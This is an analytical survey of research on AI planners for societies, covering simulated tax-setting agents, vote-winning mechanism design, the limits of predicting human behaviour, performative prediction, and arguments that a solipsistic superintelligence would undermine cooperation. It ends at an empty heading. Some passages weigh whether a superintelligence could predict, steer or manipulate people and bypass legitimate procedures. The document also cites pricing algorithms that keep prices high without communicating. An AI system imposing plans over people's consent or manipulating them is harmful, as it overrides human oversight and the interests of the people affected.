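Researchers have built small versions of such a planner since about 2020, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that raise its score. Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained one of the first, described in *The AI Economist* (2021), to set income taxes for four or ten simulated workers. The workers moved around a grid, collected wood and stone, traded, and built houses, and some earned more per house than others. Each worker learned to maximise its own benefit from after-tax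 income minus the effort of working. The planner could change the tax rates every simulated year, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares.

The researchers had the planner maximise either average utility, with extra weight for low earners, or equality multiplied by productivity. They compared its taxes with no taxes, a version of American federal rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. With four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by 8 per cent on weighted utility and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2 and 8.6 per cent. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16 per cent gain in the balance between equality and productivity.

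Saez's formula did worse than the planner because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect the others. In the simulation, a higher rate on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, so the two least skilled workers, who sold these materials, earned less. In a simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner only matched the formula.

The choice of measure also changed which of the ordinary tax systems looked better. Saez's rates always scored higher than the American ones on weighted utility, but the American rates often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

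*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking depends on workers having no responses beyond those the simulation allows. The simulated workers learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, but could not emigrate, hide their earnings or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the results were not ready for use as real policy. They also could not explain intuitively why the planner chose the rates it did, which would be a serious fault in a system whose decisions people need to contest.

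*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers with 100 characters played by a small language model. Each character had a short biography and an income potential based on American census data, and chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model set taxes to maximise the workers' total utility, with each worker's utility divided by their income. Welfare under its rates was 93 per cent higher than under the 2024 federal rates.

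Karten and colleagues say in their summary that the planner improved on Saez's approach, but their detailed results put a Saez-style schedule further ahead, at 114 per cent above the federal rates. They found that schedule by searching near the planner's own solution, so it was not an independent comparison. The planner's 93 per cent gain is also hard to interpret. Characters who said they were dissatisfied lost utility, and the penalty was so large that a tax rate one bracket out of line could halve a character's utility. Some of the gain may therefore come from how a language model simulates an entrepreneur's feelings about tax. The simulation also kept skills fixed and let workers adjust their hours immediately.

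In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of the American economy to household surveys and national accounts, and let a language model try out tax policies in it before choosing one. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when the language model chose without trying policies out. When the simulation included an epidemic, the gain was 10.29 per cent. GDP leaves out unpaid work, so a planner that maximised it would assign no value to a family staying in its old street to look after a grandmother.

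The simulated households resemble real ones much more closely as a group than individually. The distribution of their spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent. But when the model predicted how each household's spending would change, its errors were only about 12 per cent smaller than if it had assumed the average change for everyone. For working hours, they were about 6 per cent smaller. The model also put only 7.0 per cent of people at zero working hours or below, while 24.1 per cent of people in the survey reported no working hours. A tax plan tested on these households could easily misjudge its effect on people without jobs.

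### Planners tested on real people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked people which plan they preferred. In their game, four players received coins each round and could keep them or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The planner designed a rule for dividing the fund among the players, with the objective of winning votes. It trained on programs that imitated earlier players. New groups of people then tried its rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again for money.

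| Rival rule | How it divided the fund | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | each player's own contribution, plus growth | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | by the fraction of their coins each player gave | 54.5% |

The planner's rule also rewarded players for the fraction they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It won 63.3 per cent of the votes against people the researchers trained and paid to win votes. It did worst in the most unequal games, where three players had only 2 or 4 coins each. In those games it won 47.4 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

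The researchers also trained a planner with the same objective on a worse model of people, simulated players who always pursued their own gain. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this planner paid mainly the three poorer ones. The plan looked popular because they could outvote the richer player, but the richer player soon stopped contributing and the group as a whole earned less. Overall, 57.2 per cent of real players preferred the planner trained on imitations of people.

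Votes are also a flawed objective, because a majority can use them against a minority. In one of the LLM Economist's simulated elections, two workers kept voting each other in as tax planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Koster and Balaguer's team acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They also say their results do not support "AI government", because elected people should still decide which policies to carry out.

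In a later experiment with a different objective, described in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. The planner handed out resources from a shared pool. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent.

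With real players, the total was about 150 per cent higher under the learned planner than under the best simple rule, which gave people resources in proportion to what they had returned. Incomes were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. Under the proportional rule, players who returned little received little, had less to return next time, and dropped out, so no game ended with all four still taking part. The learned planner also often cut players off, but soon let them back in.

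The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the planner's main behaviours and that players could understand. It worked equally well and was more popular. The planner's objective did not include being understood or liked, so its training did not favour such a rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which each person has a local pool that serves only their neighbours.

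### From games to societies

These planners are tiny compared with a superintelligence, so their failures are weak evidence about what it could do, but their successes are more informative. A program designed to maximise real people's votes can find rules that they prefer to established alternatives. That is a reason not to assume the strong claim, that an effective planner would have to give people's purposes no weight. The same experiments support the middle claim, because every planner worked by changing what it paid people to do.

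These experiments provide less evidence about whether a planner could choose a good objective for a society, because the researchers always chose it first, whether it was weighted utility, votes, total earnings or GDP. Even in Democratic AI, players could not decide that strong feelings should count for more than weak ones, or that a minority should have a veto. More intelligence would help a planner find out what people want, but it would not settle how to weigh one household's loss against another's gain unless there is a correct answer to discover, as some philosophers believe.

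Tacchetti and colleagues, who include researchers from both the AI Economist and Democratic AI, warn that results from simulated people are only as valid as the model used to simulate them. Using real players removes part of this problem, but the players in Democratic AI spent 20 to 30 minutes on a game that paid at most £8. They had no homes, careers or neighbours at stake, and they could judge how well they had done by a single number.

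### What one measure might miss

In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) argues that a planner would damage a society by optimising it under any single evaluation function, even a carefully chosen one. People notice different problems. In the same housing plan, an engineer might see a weak foundation, a tenant the loss of her neighbours, and a lawyer a bad precedent. More data would not make them agree, because they differ about what is worth measuring. Takahashi therefore treats disagreement as a way for a society to detect errors that no one could detect alone.

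A single evaluation function keeps some of these differences and drops the rest. Once institutions act only on the score, they stop noticing problems that do not affect it. Takahashi compares this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A policy might raise GDP while destroying a traditional livelihood, and the GDP figures would not show the loss. He also denies that detecting more errors than people do gives a system the right to decide which errors matter.

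Takahashi's argument is conceptual, and he offers no experiment in which a society with one measure detects fewer errors. The argument applies more strongly to some planners than to others. A planner that judged outcomes only by GDP might well ignore a tenants' meeting, but one that wanted accurate forecasts could pay people to find its mistakes, as software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Human institutions already rely heavily on single measures such as exam results and profits, and a planner that tracked fifty measures might notice more than they do.

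One reply is to give the planner several objectives. Suppose a third policy, C, gives the two groups 8 and 3.5, for a sum of 11.5 and a product of 28. A falls 33 per cent short of the best available product, and B falls 8 per cent short of the best sum, while C is at most 7 per cent short on either measure. A planner that minimised the largest shortfall would therefore choose C, but one that minimised the average shortfall would choose B, so the designers still have to decide how to combine the measures.

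They could leave part of that decision open. The planner might act alone only when one policy was better on every measure, and otherwise present the options to residents. This drops Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking, and it is close to what Takahashi recommends. He wants AI to set out several options, with the problems each would address, ignore or create, and to leave the choice to people and their institutions. He accepts that they still need some procedure for choosing, because without one, disagreement would leave a society unable to act.

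Another reply is to make the planner uncertain about its objective. If it thinks the sum and the product are equally likely to be the right measure, and it must choose between A and B, it will pick B and expect to fall about 4 per cent short. It therefore has a reason to ask residents first if the loss from asking is smaller than that. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the product is right, its expected shortfall drops to less than 0.1 per cent, and it will probably stop asking.

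Uncertainty of this kind covers only the measures that somebody has listed. If none of them records why a family wants to stay in its old street, the planner can't recover the reason by adjusting the probabilities. It could reserve some probability for measures that nobody has thought of yet, which would give it a reason to prefer reversible plans and keep listening to complaints, but its designers would have no data for deciding how much to reserve.

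## How far ahead can human behaviour be predicted?

A planner that has settled on a measure still has to predict how each policy would score. Its prediction horizon is how far ahead its forecasts stay better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. Without this comparison, some forecasts look impressive only because the past already contains most of the answer. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, gives the example of the h-index, a score based on how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers. The score builds up over a career, so today's score predicts next year's quite well, even without any information about the scientist's future work.

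### Why better data buys so little time

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless. If the error doubles every d days, then

horizon = d × log2(largest tolerable error / error at the start)

Suppose a planner can measure something to within 0.1 per cent and has no use for a forecast that is off by more than 10 per cent. If errors double every two days, its forecasts stay useful for about 13 days. Instruments 1,000 times more precise would add only about 20 days, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. To see a year further ahead, the planner would need measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

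The doubling time matters much more than the precision. If errors doubled every ten years, the same 1,000-fold improvement in precision would add a century. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore little help in estimating how far ahead a planner can predict, unless somebody also measures how fast the errors grow.

*You can't predict a game of pinball*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a simple pinball game in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom therefore becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the position 1,000 times more finely than that would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

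AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* applies the same reasoning to minds of any ability. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the state of the universe and could calculate its entire future. According to the essay, this intellect would need perfect measurements, which quantum physics rules out. In a chaotic system, uncertainty on the scale of atoms can quickly grow to everyday size, and no amount of intelligence can recover the lost information. Weather simulations, for instance, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. The essay suggests that if parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in this way, even a superintelligence might find it hard to control a person precisely for long.

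According to the essay, even a chaotic system often has predictable statistics. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but the usual number of wet days in July is well known. Statistical prediction fails when the statistics drift unpredictably, or when the system can settle into several patterns depending on how it starts. A planner that needed only totals would still have trouble predicting them for a city that might either fill up or empty out.

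### Steering instead of forecasting

A reader commented on the essay that expert pinball players don't try to predict the whole game. They keep the ball where their flippers can reach it and avoid the areas where it bounces wildly. On this view, intelligence consists largely of making the future more manageable, so an agent could still be powerful even if it couldn't predict far ahead.

By the formula, the planner with a 13-day horizon could keep its error from growing much beyond 0.2 per cent by measuring the system again every two days and correcting it. It could keep the system on course indefinitely this way without ever forecasting more than two days ahead. In the online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter adds that the more a planner can control, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts, and cites a 2021 economics paper by Antony Millner and Daniel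 Heyen that models this trade-off.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a longer reply, objects that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't plan successfully. People do, even though they can't predict chaotic systems either. Showing that a superintelligence would plan little better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities that are useful for planning. The reply also points out that engineers can make some chaotic systems predictable. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings erratically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

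The vibration has to continue, though. A planner can steer only if it notices errors while it can still correct them. In the city example, it could move buses every few minutes, but it could not undo eight years of building or a child's schooling. A tenants' association that changed its tactics every week would also keep reversing the planner's adjustments, unless the planner was fast or powerful enough to stop it.

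### Are societies chaotic?

Nobody has shown that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense. The direct test is to start two nearly identical systems and measure how fast they diverge, which nobody can do with a society. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but treats it as an open question whether a whole brain does. Chaotic brains would not by themselves make a city chaotic, since the same number of commuters might still catch the 8.15 bus even if each one's choice of breakfast were unpredictable.

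Economists looked for chaos in economic statistics in the 1980s. William Brock and Chera Sayers reported little evidence of it in American data on output and employment in 1988. Such data series are too short and noisy to settle the matter, because random shocks can hide the pattern the tests are meant to detect.

A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came closer to running a society twice. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. The researchers assigned most visitors to eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Small early differences can therefore change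 the outcome when people copy each other, although song quality limited how much it changed in this experiment. The experiment did not measure whether the differences grew exponentially.

### Predicting single lives

The best-known test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, whose families answered questions six times over 15 years. The organisers gave competing researchers about 12,000 pieces of information on each family, from the child's birth to age nine. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018) reports that the organisers also revealed age-15 outcomes for 2,121 families. The researchers had to predict those outcomes for the rest.

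The teams predicted six outcomes: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took job training. The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it is when predicting the average. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

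Forecasts with low scores can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the results, reports that about 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. If a forecast with an R² of 0.05 gives accurate probabilities, they will typically differ from 6 per cent by about five percentage points. The forecast could distinguish a family with a 1 per cent risk from one with an 11 per cent risk. A city could use it to decide where to send help, although nearly nine in ten families with an 11 per cent risk would keep their homes.

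Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, extended the test to 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using data from birth to age nine. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than the average outcome would have. At the median, R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a formula with a single variable.

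Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with R² reaching 0.63 for whether the carer was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Much of this predictability came from things that change slowly or predictably. For example, sex and height at age nine together predicted height at 15 about as well as the best model. Outcomes concerning only a parent were more predictable than those concerning only the teenager, with median R² of 0.11 and 0.02 respectively. A planner could therefore forecast next year's rent arrears more reliably than what a nine-year-old will be like at 15.

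These results come from applying ordinary machine-learning methods to half of the sample. Cantrell and colleagues set aside the other half to check the results. They did not test newer systems trained on many kinds of data, and they say it is an open question how those would perform.

### Missing data or chance?

A forecast of someone's life can fail because the model learned badly from its data, the data left something out, or events occurred that nobody could have known about when the forecast was made. A superintelligence would presumably learn better and might collect more data, but it could not observe an accident that had not happened yet.

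Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 members of 40 families from the study to look for the sources of prediction error. They chose the families partly because the predictions for some of their children had been wrong. An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), separates learning error from irreducible error, which covers everything that even a perfect model could not work out from the information it had. A system that also had medical records and could ask more questions might be able to reduce some of the error that is irreducible with a survey.

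Chance is a serious obstacle to a plan fixed six years in advance, but a much smaller one to a planner that keeps collecting data. For example, a girl's grades might fall at 14 because of a reading difficulty that nobody had recorded when she was nine, which could have been predicted with better data. They might also fall because her father died in a car crash when she was 13. No data collected at nine would have shown this, but a planner that kept watching would learn of his death soon afterwards and could revise its forecast.

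Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed to the failure. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the plan for a later contest on predicting births, lists incomplete theories of child development, samples too small for machine learning, and inherent unpredictability as possible explanations. Each would produce low scores, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

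In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used day-by-day records of health, work, income and residence for Denmark's roughly six million inhabitants. Their model, life2vec, treats each life as a text whose sentences are events such as a diagnosis or a pay rise. From records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11 per cent higher than the best older method they compared it with.

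Savcisens and colleagues present this as evidence that detailed data make individual lives more predictable than the Fragile Families results suggested. The comparison is loose, because the two projects predicted different things, for different people, over different periods and with different scoring. Death in middle age often follows an illness already in the health records, and the model did better for people with more health events on record. A score of 0.41 is also far from perfect, and older methods came fairly close to it with the same data, so most of the improvement may come from the records rather than the model.

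*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on surveys that followed people for many years. Given someone's life so far, it correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it would happen 35.3 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When it got the event right, its estimate of the age was off by 1.15 years on average. It did worse for people between 20 and 30, when events such as moving, marrying and changing jobs happen close together. A housing planner would be especially interested in this age group.

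The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of government records, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of Britons born in 1958, found that language models given participants' essays could predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. Both results suggest that some of what looks like chance in official records reflects information that people would give if asked.

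### AI models as stand-ins for people

A planner that tested its policies on simulated residents would need a good model of human choice. The broadest attempt at one so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did. It could also predict choices in some tasks that differed from those in its training. Critics found that it still made good predictions after they removed a task's instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers. Those patterns might not carry over to a new policy.

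In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate particular people by interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each and building an AI agent from each transcript. On a standard social survey, the agents matched the real person's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. The study's headline accuracy of 85 per cent is the first figure divided by the second. The agents were less accurate at predicting how people would behave in games played for money.

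A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were simulated people built only from details such as age and sex. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, was only about 0.2, although the detailed personal information did improve it.

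Predictions about averages are much better. In a 2024 study, Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others did not, and everyone then gave an opinion. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was about as high for experiments whose results were not yet public, so the model could not simply have memorised the results. However, the model overestimated the size of the effects.

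If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the model would identify which of two messages has the larger effect about 82 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, a digital twin would identify which of two people will give the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A planner with these tools could choose the more persuasive letter to send to 10,000 tenants but would have little idea which tenants it would persuade. The simulated American economy of Mi and colleagues was also poor at predicting individual households.

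Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, but errors that the simulated people share do not. Peng and Toubia's team found that their twins were more rational than real people and relied on stereotypes. If every simulated tenant is slightly too ready to move for a lower rent, adding more of them will not correct the average. These studies also measured answers given within minutes, whereas a planner would want to know what tenants do over several years.

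### Forecasting world events

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about elections, prices, wars and other public events. In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants run by the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. One developer built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions covered about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

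*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest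 in the outcome, criticises the comparison on these grounds in *Not So Fast*. The live contest with professionals did not rely on old predictions, and it also came close to a tie.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given. An AI that only matches a price hundreds of people helped to set has not yet shown that it can predict better than they can.

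None of these tests covers the period that matters most to a social planner. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers mostly have the shortest horizons. No competent AI forecaster has existed long enough for anyone to check its five-year predictions. A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked human experts' forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than other educated people at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead people can predict evidently depends on the subject.

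Forecasters in a tournament might predict whether rents will rise next year, but a planner also needs to predict what would happen to rents if it built a new district. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Rents might tend to rise in cities that build, because cities build when many people are moving in. The planner would have to separate the effect of building from the effect of people moving in. The institute has begun to study this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

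According to the same essay, forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. This is a problem for anyone planning a society in which AI systems do much of the work, because a 20-year forecast of jobs or housing would depend on that progress.

Nobody knows whether forecasters are near the limit of what can be predicted. In a 2010 study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only about 3 to 6 per cent, which might mean that little more could be predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, and gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also guesses that abilities in general can go well beyond the human level. If she is wrong, she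 suggests, human behaviour might be only slightly more predictable and manipulable than it is now, and uncertainty might overwhelm any scheme much more complicated than today's.

In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Better data only add a fixed number of days to the forecasting horizon in the formula for chaos, but here greater skill multiplied the horizon by five. Ordinary forecasters were evidently far from the limit of how well those events could be predicted. Whether a superintelligence could multiply the horizon again depends on how close the superforecasters were to that limit.

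### How much foresight each claim needs

The weak claim, that a superintelligent planner would model people statistically, does not depend on how far ahead behaviour can be predicted. A model that forecasts a person's behaviour with an R² of only 0.03 is still a statistical model of that person. Limits on foresight support the claim, because a planner would not need probabilities if it could foresee everything each person would do.

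The middle claim requires the planner to know how its actions would change people's behaviour, on average, for as long as its plan runs. Language models from 2024 may already have been good enough at this to plan a letter meant to change opinions within a week. No one has shown that any system can make the forecasts needed for a housing scheme that takes eight years. But the planner could build the housing in stages and adjust rents every month, so that it never had to forecast far ahead. This would require constant information about residents and the power to keep intervening in their lives, so a planner that could forecast only a short way ahead might be more intrusive than one that could forecast further. The planner would also have to allow for residents who changed their behaviour because they knew what it was predicting.

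The planner in the strong claim needs no more foresight than the one in the middle claim, since the only difference is that it gives people's own purposes no weight. A planner that cared about those purposes would often need to predict further ahead. It could fill a factory next year just by predicting who will accept a flat, but to do right by a nine-year-old whose family might move, it would have to estimate what her life would be like at 30 in each district. None of the evidence so far suggests that anyone can do that well.

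## What happens to a plan when people respond to it?

What a planner has learned about tenants' behaviour under one set of rents may not hold under another. Suppose a city has cut rents in new districts a few times without warning, and each cut raised acceptances from 70 to 80 per cent. The planner then makes it a rule to cut rents whenever too few households accept. Tenants notice the rule, turn down the first offer and wait for the cut, so first-round acceptances fall below 70 per cent. The planner's earlier records were accurate, but they covered tenants who did not expect a cut.

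Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Patterns found under one policy can fail under another, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the policy to be. Lucas criticised models which implied that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. Economists still disagree about how much of this came from changed expectations and how much from other causes, such as oil prices.

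Lucas thought that reliable policy analysis had to start from tastes, technology and limits on resources, which he expected to stay the same when policy changed. A new rent policy, for example, may change a tenant's habit of accepting first offers but probably won't change her need for a short commute. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a blog post by an economist, argues that models built this way are open to the same objection. Lucas's assumption that policy doesn't change tastes may also be wrong for a planner that can talk to every tenant.

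### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a related problem. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Suppose the city's planner forecasts what percentage of tenants in a block will fall behind on their rent, and demands larger deposits where the forecast is high. The deposits use up tenants' savings, so more of them fall behind. On average, the outcome is

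10 + e × forecast

where e measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If e is 0.5 and the planner forecasts 10 per cent, 15 per cent fall behind. It raises its forecast to 15, then to 17.5 and 18.75, and eventually settles at 20. If e is 1.2, its forecasts run 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing until they reach 100 per cent.

Perdomo and colleagues would call the forecast of 20 performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces, even if those outcomes are bad. If the planner had forecast zero and demanded no extra deposits, only 10 per cent of tenants would have fallen behind. But a planner that cared only about accuracy would choose the policy that doubles arrears, because the forecast of 20 is correct and the forecast of zero would have been wrong.

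In general, repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The penalty for errors has a minimum curvature of γ around the best forecast, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. In the rent example with squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if the condition fails.

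Retraining can also be slow. Each round halves the distance to the stable point when e is 0.5, but removes only a tenth of it when e is 0.9. At 0.9, the planner needs about 22 rounds to get ten times closer. If each round requires a year of rent payments, that takes 22 years, however fast the planner thinks.

Using old data can help forecasts settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the planner forecasts delays, so that e is −1.2. Starting from 4 minutes, the planner's forecasts run 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, with growing swings. If it averages each new result with its previous forecast, they run 4, 4.6 and 4.54, and soon settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that a more general method, which uses data from earlier rounds, converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining. *When Predictions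 Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes other variants, including one that protects underrepresented groups while the model settles.

A planner that keeps revising its plan as people respond to it can settle on a plan that is bad even by its own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which repeated retraining converges on the model with the largest error, when the error includes the model's effect on outcomes.

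Performative prediction also simplifies people. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond but doesn't model what they want. Perdomo and colleagues further assume that the same model always produces the same responses, which would not hold if tenants learned from one year to the next.

### The argument against a solipsistic planner

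Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this problem to superintelligence in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They object to three assumptions in the usual way of building AI: that the world produces data independently of what the system does, that the world will be the same after the system's release as during training, and that the system is a lone optimiser and everyone else is part of its environment.

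A Markov decision process assumes fixed transition probabilities, p(s' | s, a). Once people can observe the planner's policy, π, and adapt to it, these probabilities depend on the policy and become p_π(s' | s, a). The planner is then in a Markov game, and its score on historical data, J_train, can differ from its score in use, J_deploy.

Trivedi and colleagues call a planner self-undermining if a change that raises J_train lowers J_deploy. Suppose the city's planner makes its messages to tenants a little pushier. On last year's data, this gains 3 acceptances per 100 households. But tenants who notice the pressure start ignoring all its messages, which loses 5 acceptances per 100. The planner ends up with 2 fewer acceptances per 100, although every test on old data showed an improvement.

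The paper describes three channels of adaptation:

- People change their habits and skills. Those who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and writers who use auto-complete choose less varied words.
- Institutions change their rules. Universities rewrote their honour codes after they began using plagiarism detectors, for instance.
- Other algorithms adapt. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and automated devices on an electricity grid can all respond to a price signal at once and make demand less stable.

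These adaptations can push a society from one self-sustaining pattern of behaviour into a worse one. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people are unable to dine while tables stand empty, even though every system has done what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society negotiates its way to good patterns and away from bad ones. A system that treats everyone else as part of its environment does not take part in that process.

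The paper also makes an argument about legitimacy, which would apply even if a superintelligence could foresee every response. People in open societies disagree about values and expect to be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures. A planner that imposed its calculated result would skip those procedures. People who considered the arrangement illegitimate would resist it, evade it or withdraw from it until it stopped working.

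The paper proves only a small part of this. Its one new proposition, with a sketched proof, is that a planner undermines itself if other people's adaptations harm it and are large enough to outweigh its direct gain. The proposition assumes both conditions, so it explains how a planner can undermine itself but not how often this happens. The paper also cites an older theorem that finite Markov games always have an equilibrium, though often more than one. It argues from examples, without proof, that more capable systems provoke sharper adaptation, that scale will not solve the problem, and that legitimacy rules out unilateral planning.

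In some of those examples, people could become easier to plan for. Those who navigate badly without their phones, or who write in the phrases that software suggests, have become more dependent and more alike, which is a loss to them. The legitimacy argument also depends on people being able to resist or withdraw, but unpopular governments have sometimes lasted for decades.

### Could a planner include people's responses in its model?

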